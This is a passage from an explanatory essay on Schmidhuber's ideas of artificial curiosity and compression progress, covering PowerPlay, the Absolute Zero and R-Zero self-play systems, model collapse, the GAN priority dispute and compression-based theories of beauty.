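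In the second experiment, a recurrent network could move an 81-by-81-pixel window in four directions over a photograph of Lugano. It received 25 brightness values from the window, with finer detail at the centre. To create a new task, the search generated a set of input numbers for which the network didn't yet finish its computation in time, then altered a few weights at random until the network did. The network's internal state when it stopped became the correct answer, which later versions had to reproduce.

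The network learned 340 tasks within eight hours on an ordinary PC. Of these, 67 were new sequences of actions and 273 were simplifications of the network. A typical skill used about 600 of the 1,120 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 weights on average, although the search tried changing anywhere from one to fifteen. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to PowerPlay's bias toward changes it can check quickly. Small changes are also less likely to break an old skill, which would produce the same pattern even if checking took no time.

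The results show that the loop can run for hours without forgetting, but not that the skills it learned were useful. A simplification could qualify by reducing the sum of the squared weights by as little as a thousandth. Srivastava and colleagues describe one run in detail and report that others were consistent with it, but they do not compare the method with any other. They also left the most important test for later, which is whether a network trained on its own tasks learns outside tasks any faster. Schmidhuber concedes that self-made tasks may even slow the search for solutions to some outside tasks.

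### Choosing among goals that somebody else supplied

When the tasks already exist, the agent only has to choose between them, and learning progress can guide the choice. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves and colleagues (2017) treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each task was a machine, and the reward was the progress a neural network made by practising that task. They measured progress as the rise in the network's accuracy or in its complexity. Greater complexity can count as progress because a two-part code favours a larger model only if that model saves bits overall.

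A gambler has to try each machine several times, which is impractical with thousands of goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, instead trained a language model to predict an agent's chance of success at any goal from the goal's description. The predictor learns from the outcomes of recent attempts, and the system stores older copies of it. The estimated progress on a goal g is

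ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_past(g) |

where C is the predicted chance of success according to the current predictor or an older copy. The agent then practises goals in proportion to this number. Because of the absolute value, it also returns to goals it is forgetting. And because the predictor reads the goals as text, success at growing one plant can raise its estimates for other plants. This is a learned version of the cue that the boxes' colours provided, though MAGELLAN measures recent progress and assumes that more will follow.

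Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. They gave an agent built on a language model with 248 million parameters 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion where there was no water. Only about 25 goals involved growing carnivores. In results averaged over eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success in every category. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores.

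Another agent, which tracked progress over groups of goals defined by experts, learned faster than MAGELLAN. All the agents made some of their choices at random. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved a carnivore. The experts had sorted the goals into five groups, with all the impossible ones together, so a random choice of group led to carnivores one time in five. MAGELLAN's predictions were nearly as accurate as those made with expert groups, so its main handicap was that it came across rare goals less often. On goals the agents had never practised, the average error in the predicted success rate was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with separate tracking.

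The advantage may not hold in larger settings. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from small models in a controlled text world to open-ended learning in the real world.

### A language model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent the tasks as well. One model plays two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task is based on a short Python program. The solver has to predict the program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of input-output examples. The computer runs the proposed program to get the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't have to know it.

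The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. If a share s of its attempts at a task succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

When the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks the solver can do at all, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty the most.

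Zhao and colleagues intend the reward to represent the improvement expected from practising a task, but it only measures how difficult the task is now. Suppose a program scrambles its input through a long chain of arithmetic and returns the last digit, so the solver can only guess and is right one time in ten. With eight attempts, the proposer earns about 0.47 on average. It earns about 0.50 for a task that the solver is learning and gets right half the time. The proposer can keep earning the reward for the scrambled digits for as long as the solver fails to learn them, which is the noisy-television problem again. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. This check removes many programs that use real randomness, but it would not remove this one, because the same input always gives the same digit.

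The training nevertheless worked well. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same starting point. Self-made problems were therefore roughly as good as human-made ones here, and which gave the higher score depended on the starting model.

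Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the general-purpose model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Output-prediction tasks only | 43.3 |
| Proposer not shown earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer writes tasks but gets no training | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Without any training of the proposer, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7 points. Most of the benefit came from practising on varied problems with reliable answers, and at most a fifth came from the reward meant to track learning. Showing the proposer some earlier tasks and asking for different ones contributed about twice as much as that reward.

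### What Absolute Zero owes to PowerPlay

Both systems look for tasks just beyond the solver's current ability, and both can start from almost nothing. The only example given to Absolute Zero was a program that returns its input. Unlike PowerPlay, it doesn't retest old tasks before accepting a change, so nothing guarantees that the model keeps its earlier skills. It also doesn't reward solving an old task more efficiently. Zhao and colleagues credit Schmidhuber's work of 2003 and 2011 with the idea of having one agent invent questions for another, though they compare their reward to later research on generating training environments.

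In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) claims a longer history. He says his 1987 diploma thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, and that he has combined self-improvement with artificial curiosity since the 1990s. In one 1997 system, two programs proposed experiments and bet on the results, and the winner took the loser's stake. This resembles a proposer and a solver in competition. But Schmidhuber reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for systems whose learning algorithm can rewrite itself, and Absolute Zero doesn't meet that standard because a fixed learning algorithm updates its model throughout. Schmidhuber is also arguing for his own priority, and an early publication doesn't show that later designers built on it.

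### Why self-made exercises stop working

R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains two copies of a language model, one to write mathematics problems and one to solve them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that the problem-writer gets more reward for problems that leave the solver uncertain and less for repeating itself. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero improved for a few rounds and then levelled off. *SPADE* describes a newer system that stores past environments to guide the creation of new ones.

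Repetition is one cause of such plateaus. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that generated problems can differ in wording but exercise the same skill, and that a problem-writer can return to old problems when the system checks for repetition only within the current batch. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) restricted the problem-writer's vocabulary in R-Zero to force it to vary its output. The scores of a solver with eight billion parameters rose by an average of 4.4 points, so lack of variety had been limiting its performance.

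*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also reports that when the reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, the problem-writer drifts towards artificially complicated problems from which the solver learns nothing, much like the scrambled digits. *OpenSIR* (2025) uses a broader score, which peaks at a chosen success rate and adds credit for long solutions and for problems unlike earlier ones. The credit for novelty should discourage repetition, but a long solution may be merely tedious.

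The answers can be a problem too. When no program can check them, R-Zero and similar systems have the solver answer several times and treat the most common answer as correct. A solver that answers 7 to every question would then get a perfect score. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to agree with themselves learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer. It also cites cases in which the score on the target task kept rising while the answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

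Without checks, this kind of training can end in model collapse, where the output loses much of its variety. Suppose a model uses a rare word once in every thousand words on average. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear in a 1,000-word text it writes. A new model that copies the frequencies in that text will then never use the word, and neither will any later model trained on its output. Each generation's text becomes easier to compress, but only because it contains less. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 that found this kind of collapse, and argues that once a model has learned all it can from its own exercises, further training amounts to imitating itself.

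Filtering the generated tasks can keep training from collapsing. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separated the gate, which decides which tasks may enter training, from the reward for answering them. With a strict gate, training remained stable under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the gate, none of these rewards kept training stable. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse, because clean tasks helped the solver settle on consistent wrong answers sooner. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), treats collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward fails, but these experiments suggest that the gate matters much more. However, a model can remain stable without learning anything.

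Most of the later systems get help from outside. Absolute Zero relies on Python, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) on a search engine. Other systems take their questions and answers from documents or start from a few human-labelled examples. Even a system advertised as using no data depends on what its language model learned from human text. An agent of this kind can invent problems only where something can check the answers, and checking is easy for short programs but much harder for historical explanations or scientific theories.

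### Asking what people would find interesting

Even a reliable checker can't distinguish an important problem from a pointless one. An agent that has learned to stack three blocks could keep making measurable progress by stacking them a little further to the left each time. *OMNI* (2023) proposes asking a language model which of the learnable tasks people would find interesting, on the grounds that human writing already contains many such judgements. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. In a second check, the model compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

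Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they object that what teaches a person something may not teach a machine. A language model also has no special insight into what it is about to learn itself. This is a good argument against replacing a measure of progress with the model's judgement. The argument is weaker if the agent measures progress separately and uses the model only to discard pointless tasks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's concern about unexplored fields would still apply, because the model has few human judgements to draw on there.

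## Were generative adversarial networks a case of artificial curiosity?

Absolute Zero's proposer gets the most reward for problems that its solver nearly always fails. Schmidhuber set up a similar contest in 1990 between a controller and a world model that predicts the results of the controller's actions. In this scheme, called adversarial curiosity, the controller is rewarded for the errors that the model learns to reduce. A generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the best-known methods in machine learning, consists of a generator, which produces imitation data such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the imitations from real examples. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019; published in *Neural Networks* in 2020) argues that GANs are an application of adversarial curiosity.

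The mathematics of generative adversarial networks closely matches that of the earlier work on artificial curiosity, after one correction. The case that the earlier work influenced the later is much weaker. These are separate questions, and neither settles who should get the credit.

### A controller rewarded for its model's errors

In the 1990 system, the controller receives observations and outputs an action. The world model sees the action too, and predicts the observation y that will follow. If ŷ is the prediction, both networks compete over the same quantity:

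V = E[ Σ |y − ŷ|² ], summed over all time steps

The world model changes its weights to lower V, while the controller changes its own weights to raise V. Some of the controller's units produce random values, so it can respond to the same situation in different ways.

The controller has to find out which actions will raise the error without knowing how the environment works. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes how it can learn this kind of thing through the model. Some of the controller's inputs signal pain and should stay at zero. The model learns to predict these inputs, and calculus then gives the amount by which a small change in each of the controller's weights would change the predicted pain. The controller adjusts its weights to reduce the predicted pain.

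*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) added an output unit for curiosity. As *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains, this unit learned to predict the model's own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that activated it. The controller therefore maximised an estimate of the error, which could be wrong, and it also had to avoid pain. The working system only approximated the contest over V. But in 2010, before GANs became famous, Schmidhuber was already describing the 1990 reward as proportional to the model's prediction errors.

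The curiosity reward also helps keep a controller and a model from getting stuck when they learn at the same time. The 1990 paper warns that the controller may keep repeating the same silly actions, so the model never learns what other actions would do. When the controller is rewarded for the model's errors, repeating an action soon stops earning reward, provided the model can learn to predict the result.

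### A generator rewarded for fooling a discriminator

The GAN of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, has no sequence of actions. The generator G receives random numbers z and outputs a sample, G(z). The discriminator D sees one sample at a time, either real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the objective, in which x is a real example:

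min over G, max over D:  E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, this is a code length, the average number of bits needed to record one "real" label and one "generated" label using the discriminator's probabilities. If the discriminator always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, each label takes 0.15 bits. If it can't tell the samples apart, each label takes one bit. The discriminator learns to shorten this code, and the generator learns to lengthen it.

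The generator can't make a good discriminator use more than one bit per label, because the discriminator can always answer 1/2. The generator can reach that limit only if its samples have the same distribution as the real data. If some image were more common among the real examples, the discriminator could use that to save bits. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this solution is unique when the generator and discriminator can be any functions.

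Real networks are more limited, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees for minimax games don't cover them. Engineers also change the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator may give a poor imitation a probability of only 0.001 of being real, and the generator's term in the formula is then almost flat. Making the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead gives it a learning signal about a thousand times as strong at that point. The generator still gains by fooling the discriminator, but the two objectives are no longer exact opposites. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) accordingly treats the game as zero-sum only for some choices of cost function.

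### From one system to the other

Schmidhuber gets from the 1990 system to a GAN by restricting what the controller and its environment can do:

1. Each trial consists of a single action.
2. The controller receives no observation. It uses its random units to output a pattern, such as an image.
3. In a fixed share of trials, a real pattern from a collection supplied by the user replaces the controller's output.
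4. The environment returns 1 if the pattern belongs to the collection and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The world model sees the pattern and predicts this bit, and the controller's reward is the model's error.

The controller has become the generator and the world model has become the discriminator.

Limiting the controller to one blind action is a legitimate restriction, and its random units serve the same purpose as the random numbers a GAN's generator receives. The 1990 system used squared error and the 2014 GAN used logarithms, but this difference matters little because some later GANs also use squared error. The extra unit that predicted the model's error is no longer necessary, because the error can now be calculated directly from the controller's output.

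Replacing the output with real patterns is a bigger change than it looks, because it brings in the whole training set, which nothing in the 1990 scheme requires. Schmidhuber compares this replacement to the common practice of making a reinforcement learning agent act at random in a fixed share of cases. But those random actions come from the agent's own repertoire, whereas an image made of random pixels will practically never be a face, so somebody has to supply the faces. Without them, the world model would see almost nothing but zeros and learn to predict zero every time, and the controller's reward would disappear.

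It also takes away a choice that a curious controller might make. Schmidhuber suggests letting the controller pick the real images that are still difficult for the model. To his knowledge, standard GANs rarely do this.

### What does the environment report?

Taken literally, the reduction fails at the fourth step, because a GAN labels a sample by where it came from, while Schmidhuber's environment labels it by whether it belongs to the collection.

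Suppose the collection contains only two patterns, A and B, in equal numbers, and the generator has learned to output each of them half the time. In a GAN with as many real samples as generated ones, an A is equally likely to be real or generated, so the discriminator needs one bit per label and the generator has reached its optimum. In Schmidhuber's environment, the answer for A is always 1, whether it is real or generated. The world model soon learns this, and the controller then gets no reward for perfect imitation. It would get more from near misses that the model still mistakes for members of the collection, until the model learned to recognise those as well.

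The fix is to have the environment report whether the pattern came from the controller or the collection. The 1990 scheme allows such an environment, so a GAN can still be a special case of it. The difference also rarely shows up in training, because a generator almost never reproduces a real photograph pixel for pixel, so the two kinds of label nearly always agree.

But the repair invalidates another of Schmidhuber's points. He says noise is no problem in the GAN setting because the environment always gives the same answer to the same pattern. Once the label records the source, the same pattern can get either answer, and at the GAN's optimum the labels are as unpredictable as fair coin flips. The generator then resembles an agent in front of the noisy television, since it earns the highest available reward for a bit that nobody can learn to predict. The GAN has succeeded at this point, because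 its samples are indistinguishable from real ones, but a curious agent in the same position would have failed, because its world model has stopped learning.

The two systems were meant to produce different things. In the 1990 system, the controller's experiments serve to improve the world model. GANs focus mainly on generating samples (Goodfellow, 2017, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*), so the useful product is normally the generator. Schmidhuber calls GANs "an application" of adversarial curiosity in his abstract, which is more accurate than "special cases" in his title, because someone first has to think of putting a dataset in the environment and asking where each sample came from.

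### Codes that resist prediction

Goodfellow and colleagues named predictability minimization, a different method of Schmidhuber's, as the most relevant earlier work with competing networks. Schmidhuber introduced the method in 1991 as a way to find compact descriptions of data.

An encoder sees an item of data, such as an image, and turns it into a code of several numbers between 0 and 1. A predictor sees all but one of these numbers and predicts the missing one. If c_i is the i-th number and P_i is its prediction from the others, the two networks compete over

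V = E[ Σ (c_i − P_i)² ], summed over all i

The predictor lowers V and the encoder raises it. With the best possible predictor, the error for each number is its variance minus the part that the other numbers explain. The encoder therefore does best when its numbers vary as much as possible and are independent of one another.

Schmidhuber gives an example with eight equally likely patterns and three code numbers. If the encoder makes all three numbers equal, the predictor is always right and V is zero. If each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, the best prediction is always 1/2. V is then 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, the highest value possible, and each pattern has its own code from 000 to 111. With independent numbers, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its code numbers, so the code lengths of the numbers add up, here to three bits.

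The proof that the encoder's objective favours such codes covers only binary codes. In 1990s experiments on images, the method produced units that responded to bars at a particular angle, or to a bright spot with dark surroundings, much like detectors known from neuroscience.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* lists three differences between this method and GANs:

- Competition is all that trains a GAN, whereas predictability minimization only encourages independence in a network that has some other task.
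- The discriminator receives the generator's entire output as its input, whereas predictability minimization compares single numbers with their predictions.
- A GAN is a minimax game, whereas predictability minimization is an ordinary minimisation problem.

Schmidhuber replies that predictability minimization is a minimax game and needs no other task. He quotes his 1996 and 1999 papers, which state that the code units maximise essentially the same function that the predictors minimise. He is right about those systems, but the 2014 description fits some earlier variants better, since the first peer-reviewed paper on the method included an optional decoder to reconstruct the data and an optional term to increase variance.

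Predictability minimization does differ from a GAN in that it turns data into codes, while a GAN turns random codes into data. Schmidhuber describes them as two halves of the same cycle. He says that predictability minimization could generate new data from random codes if a decoder were attached. But he concedes that, as far as he knows, no paper on the method mentioned this use, which is the one that made GANs famous.

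### Betting on experiments

Adversarial curiosity rewards the controller for the model's errors whether or not the model learns from them, so it doesn't reward progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewarded improvement instead, and he tested it in an artificial world with 100 states and partly random reactions. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times as fast as with random exploration. The paper doesn't compare this reward with the 1990 one, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

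Schmidhuber's 1997 system kept the contest but changed how it is won. A single agent has two "brains", each a set of adjustable probabilities for choosing program instructions. They jointly build an experiment, which is a program that ends with a yes or a no and may act on the world or only calculate something. Both brains can predict the answer. If their predictions differ and both agree to bet, the agent runs the experiment and the winner takes a stake from the loser.

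With a stake of 1, a brain that wins a share q of its bets earns 2q − 1 per bet on average. Neither brain can expect to profit from a fair coin, where q is 1/2. If both already know the answer, they have nothing to bet on. A brain can profit steadily only from outcomes that it can predict and the other gets wrong. At q = 0.9 it earns 0.8 per bet, until the loser learns the answer or refuses to bet. Schmidhuber also suggests a small charge for each computing step, which would make betting on coins a loss and favour simple experiments.

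This comes much closer to a reward for learning progress, because one brain must have learned something that the other hasn't. But one brain's gain is the other's loss, so the agent's total reward is zero before charges. If both brains make the same discovery at the same moment, neither earns anything for it. The stake also doesn't depend on how many bits the knowledge saves, so a brain could win as much by memorising one arbitrary fact as by finding a law that shortens the whole record.

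| System | What one player sees and outputs | What the other player sees and outputs | What they compete over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial curiosity (1990) | The controller sees observations and outputs actions | The world model sees observations and actions, and predicts the next observation | The model's prediction error |
| Predictability minimization (1991) | The encoder sees data and outputs a code | The predictor sees all code numbers but one, and predicts the missing one | The predictor's squared error |
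| Betting game (1997) | One brain helps to design an experiment and predicts its result | The other brain does the same | The stake |
| GAN (2014) | The generator sees random numbers and outputs a sample | The discriminator sees a sample and outputs the probability that it is real | The code length of the labels |

In Schmidhuber's comparison, a GAN always runs the same experiment, testing whether a pattern belongs to a given set, while the two brains in his own system can invent almost any question that a program can answer.

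### Influence and credit

A formal resemblance doesn't show that Goodfellow's group got the idea from Schmidhuber, and Schmidhuber's paper, which compares the methods, offers no evidence of borrowing. The 2014 paper discusses predictability minimization, so the group knew of that method by the time they published, but this doesn't show that GANs came from it. The idea of opposed learners also predates 1990. Schmidhuber himself mentions a program from 1959 that learned by playing against itself.

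The disagreement became public in December 2016, when Schmidhuber interrupted *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Goodfellow, 2016), a tutorial at the NIPS conference in Barcelona, to ask how GANs differed from predictability minimization. Goodfellow answered that they had already discussed this by email, and continued the tutorial. He later wrote on Quora that he saw no significant connection between the two methods. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own paper, which describes predictability minimization as the most relevant earlier work on competing networks. It also does not answer the argument based on the 1990 system.

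The 2014 paper was clearly influential. It received more than 10,000 citations on Google Scholar in 2020 alone, according to *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021). The conference, now called NeurIPS, gave it a Test of Time award in 2024, and the 2026 survey of mathematical programming still credits Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing the adversarial framework.

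Other accounts give Schmidhuber more credit. A biography on the European Commission's website states that he introduced the principles of GANs in 1990–91. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022), from Schmidhuber's group, also presents GANs as a later application of artificial curiosity. Neither is an independent historical study. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier more cautiously calls the 1991 paper on curiosity and boredom the first peer-reviewed paper on a "GAN-style" adversarial system, preceded by a 1990 technical report. In the essay's subtitle, akmaier also asks readers not to erase the decades of work that made such ideas scale.

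"GAN-style" is about right for the contest Schmidhuber published 24 years before the GAN paper, in which one neural network generates what another must learn to predict. A history of GANs that leaves it out is incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues turned such a contest into a way of imitating a dataset and proved what its ideal solution would be. Schmidhuber's scheme was general enough to include GANs, but he doesn't point to any paper from those 24 years in which he used it to imitate a dataset.

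## Is beauty compressibility, and is interest its rate of change?

A GAN's generator earns its reward for pictures that pass as real, whether or not anyone would enjoy looking at them. Schmidhuber thinks compression can account for the enjoyment as well. He separates how beautiful a thing is from how interesting it is, and defines both in bits. For data D and an observer in state O(t), which includes everything the observer knows at time t, the definitions are

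B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits the observer needs to encode D)

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

B is subjective beauty and I is interestingness. For an observer who hasn't yet spotted the pattern, the record of 1,000 alternating symbols has a beauty of −1,000. Learning the pattern raises this to −15.5, so that step has an interestingness of about 985. Afterwards the record is just as beautiful but no longer interesting. As Schmidhuber puts it, "known beauty is boring". When D is the observer's whole history, I is the compression progress that serves as intrinsic reward, so the observer is rewarded for interestingness and never for beauty itself.

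The 2009 revision of *Driven by Compression Progress* omits the minus sign from Schmidhuber's definition of beauty. It makes beauty proportional to the number of bits required, so white noise would be the most beautiful thing there is. This is clearly a slip, because he goes on to prefer the shortest description. The minus sign appears on his overview page and in *A Formal Theory of Creativity to Model the Creation of Art* (Schmidhuber, 2012).

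### Beautiful compared with what?

Schmidhuber calls the pattern with the shortest description the most beautiful, but only among patterns that the observer already regards as comparable. Without this restriction, a blank sheet would count as more beautiful than a painting, and so would a thumbnail of the painting, because both take fewer bits to encode. In *Facial Beauty and Fractal Geometry*, Schmidhuber (1998) applies this to portraits. A realistic picture of a woman's face has to keep its features within certain limits of shape and size, and only pictures within those limits are compared for simplicity.

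The restriction is sensible, but Schmidhuber doesn't say how an observer sorts things into comparable groups, and the sorting may already depend on taste. If viewers dislike a very plain face, a defender of the theory can always say that the viewers didn't count it as a realistic face. To test the definition, a researcher would have to settle the groups before asking anyone what is beautiful.

### A face on a grid and a butterfly made of circles

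A compressor that has processed many faces can save bits by storing a prototype and recording only how each new face deviates from it. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a measurement one standard deviation from the prototype takes 0.7 bits more than one that matches it, and a measurement two standard deviations away takes 2.9 more. A face one standard deviation off in twenty independent measurements takes about 14 bits more than the prototype. So faces near the prototype should be the most beautiful. Schmidhuber adds that people should like faces similar to their own, because seeing themselves in the mirror every day influences their prototype.

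People find average faces attractive, a result that goes back to Francis Galton's blended photographs of 1878. But Schmidhuber also cites a 1994 study by Perrett, May and Yoshikawa, in which exaggerating certain deviations from the average could make a face even more attractive. If the average is the prototype, the exaggerated faces take more bits to encode, so some other regularity would have to offset the extra bits.

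Schmidhuber used geometry to construct a face. He divided each side of a square into 16 equal parts and joined some of the division points to make three overlapping grids, one at 45 degrees and two tilted by about 7 degrees in opposite directions. Then he added finer lines halfway between neighbouring ones. The lines and their intersections determine the main outlines of the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and face. All 14 people he asked called the face beautiful and preferred it to each of six faces from the 1994 study.

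This is weak evidence for the definition. Schmidhuber had tried hundreds of other designs, and he based some of the colours on a photograph of a real person. He doesn't report a control version with the same colouring and slightly misplaced features, which could have shown whether the grid mattered. He also concedes that the skin texture and other details have no obvious short description, so the grid shortens only part of the picture's code. The code must also specify which grid lines the face uses. Each choice takes four bits if there are 16 lines and eight if there are 256, so a fine enough grid would fit any face without saving any bits.

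Few viewers can work out the grid by looking, which matters because the definition concerns the observer's own code, not the shortest possible program. Schmidhuber suggests that viewers discover the regularity subconsciously, and notes that the early visual system of mammals contains detectors for edges at particular angles. When most lines in a face run along a detector's preferred angle or at right angles to it, the detector is nearly always fully on or off, so its state takes about one bit to record instead of the several bits an intermediate value would take.

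In *Low-Complexity Art*, Schmidhuber (1997) had already required that a drawing look right, that a short program generate it, and that a typical viewer be able to see that the program is short. One of his examples shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower. He starts with a circular frame and draws a second circle of the same size, centered on the frame's leftmost point. Wherever two circles of equal size meet, he draws two more centered on that point, one the same size and one half as large, and he keeps repeating this step. Every line in the drawing is an arc of one of these circles and ends where circles meet. Small circles take more bits to specify, so Schmidhuber kept to a few fairly large ones.

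He reports, without giving numbers, that people who understand the construction tend to appreciate the drawing more. The theory predicts this, since the picture stays the same and only the viewer's code for it gets shorter.

### Is there an ideal mixture of order and complexity?

Earlier formulas assigned a value to the object alone. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed M = O/C, where M is aesthetic value, O is order and C is complexity. Doubling a design's complexity without adding order would halve its value. The psychologist Hans Eysenck compared the formula with people's judgments and found that order and complexity both added to beauty, according to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*. The philosopher Max Bense argued in 1969 for an ideal ratio between expected and unexpected information, which he put at 1/e, or about 37%. (The same number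 has a special place in information theory. An element that makes up 37% of a message contributes more to its average information, −p log2 p, than a rarer or a commoner one.)

Schmidhuber needs no such constant. An observer has nothing to learn from a very simple object and cannot soon learn anything from a very complicated one, so interest peaks somewhere in between. The peak depends on the observer and moves as the observer learns, which is an advantage over a fixed ratio because people's tastes differ and change.

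It also makes the theory harder to refute. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* lists studies in which liking fell with complexity, rose with it, or peaked in the middle. Schmidhuber's two quantities can explain all three results. Liking would fall if viewers were rating beauty, peak if they were rating interest, and rise if none of the pictures was complex enough to reach the peak. To test these explanations, researchers would have to estimate the viewers' code lengths separately, before and after they looked at the pictures.

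### Static, blank canvases and car parks

In Schmidhuber's theory, white noise is neither beautiful nor interesting only if the observer records every pixel. It then takes the maximum number of bits, and no amount of study will reduce them. But people can hardly tell one screen of static from another, and an observer who remembered only "grey static" would need only a few more bits for it than for a blank wall. Schmidhuber can reply that his observer stores everything, but then it is less clear that the observer resembles a person.

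If beauty is compressibility, a blank canvas is almost as beautiful as anything can be. Schmidhuber would answer that it isn't comparable with a painting, and that a gallery visitor walks past it out of boredom because there is nothing in it to learn. The theory allows beautiful things to be boring. This answer works well enough, provided that a visitor who calls the canvas ugly is really complaining of boredom.

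A favourite picture is harder for the theory to explain. By the hundredth viewing, its owner should have learned nearly all they ever will from it, so by the theory it should be beautiful but boring. Yet people hang the pictures they love where they will see them every day. Perhaps the owner keeps finding new regularities in a rich painting, or learns other things that connect with it. Where neither is true, Schmidhuber has to attribute the pleasure to external reward, because in his theory beauty brings no intrinsic reward once it stops increasing.

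Familiarity is another problem for the definition of beauty. An observer who has memorised a picture can encode it in a few bits as "that one again", so all memorised pictures would be about equally beautiful, even a screen of static. Counting the bits in the observer's memory prevents this when calculating the reward over the observer's whole history. But the observer uses the same memory for everything, and Schmidhuber gives no rule for dividing its length among individual pictures.

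A concrete car park with identical bays on every floor can be ugly even though it is regular and takes few bits to describe. Schmidhuber's definition implies only that it is more beautiful than a comparable car park with irregular bays, which may be true. He could also attribute its ugliness to unpleasant associations, such as the memory of walking through it at night.

He treats a song that someone loves because it reminds them of their first kiss in the same way. That pleasure is external, and he calls his own notion of beauty "pristine" because it leaves such pleasures out. This is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily mean by beauty. People rating pictures in an experiment will probably mix the two kinds of pleasure.

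### Do people like what is easy to see?

Psychologists have a related idea called processing fluency. *Beauty and the beholder* summarises it as the view that people judge something more positively the more quickly and efficiently they process it. Ease of processing differs from code length, because a short program can take a long time to run, but both should usually favour things that are simple, symmetrical or typical of their kind.

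Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, tested a version of this using 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes and enjoyment ratings from 1,118 people, with about 50 ratings per image. They counted how many units each image activated in a neural network trained to recognise objects and scenes, as a stand-in for the energy a visual system would use. Images that activated more units had slightly lower ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.16. Only 18 of 1,000 untrained networks with the same architecture gave a stronger negative correlation. This fits the view that simplicity depends on what the observer has learned, although the study compared trained and untrained networks and didn't follow a single viewer as they learned.

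With a separate weight for each layer of the network, Tang and colleagues could account for 13.3% of the variation in the ratings. But some of those weights can be positive, so the figure doesn't measure how strongly people prefer less activity. In brain scans of four people, the strongest correlation among eight visual regions was −0.10, or about 1% of the variation, and one region showed no correlation. Neither active units nor oxygen use is a count of bits. The blank-canvas problem also remains, because Tang and colleagues accept that a blank white room is too tedious to give pleasure but leave tedium out of their study.

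Symmetry should also raise ratings, because a compressor can describe half of a symmetrical image and reflect it. It does in experiments with abstract geometric patterns, according to *Aesthetic evaluation and the perceived properties of Chinese characters*. But in *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), images with more left-right symmetry tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.344). This may be partly because the collection mixed unmodified images with uglified and beautified ones, and the uglified images were the most symmetrical on average. Contrast energy, a measure of complexity, had a small positive correlation with ratings across the whole collection (0.171) and none among the unmodified images. Neither result supports a general preference for simplicity.

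*Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images* varied the balance between coarse and fine detail in images. Viewers clearly noticed the change in complexity, but their preferences changed only modestly.

### Has anyone measured the change?

All these studies compare different images. Interestingness is about one object and one observer over time, and the evidence on that is thinner.

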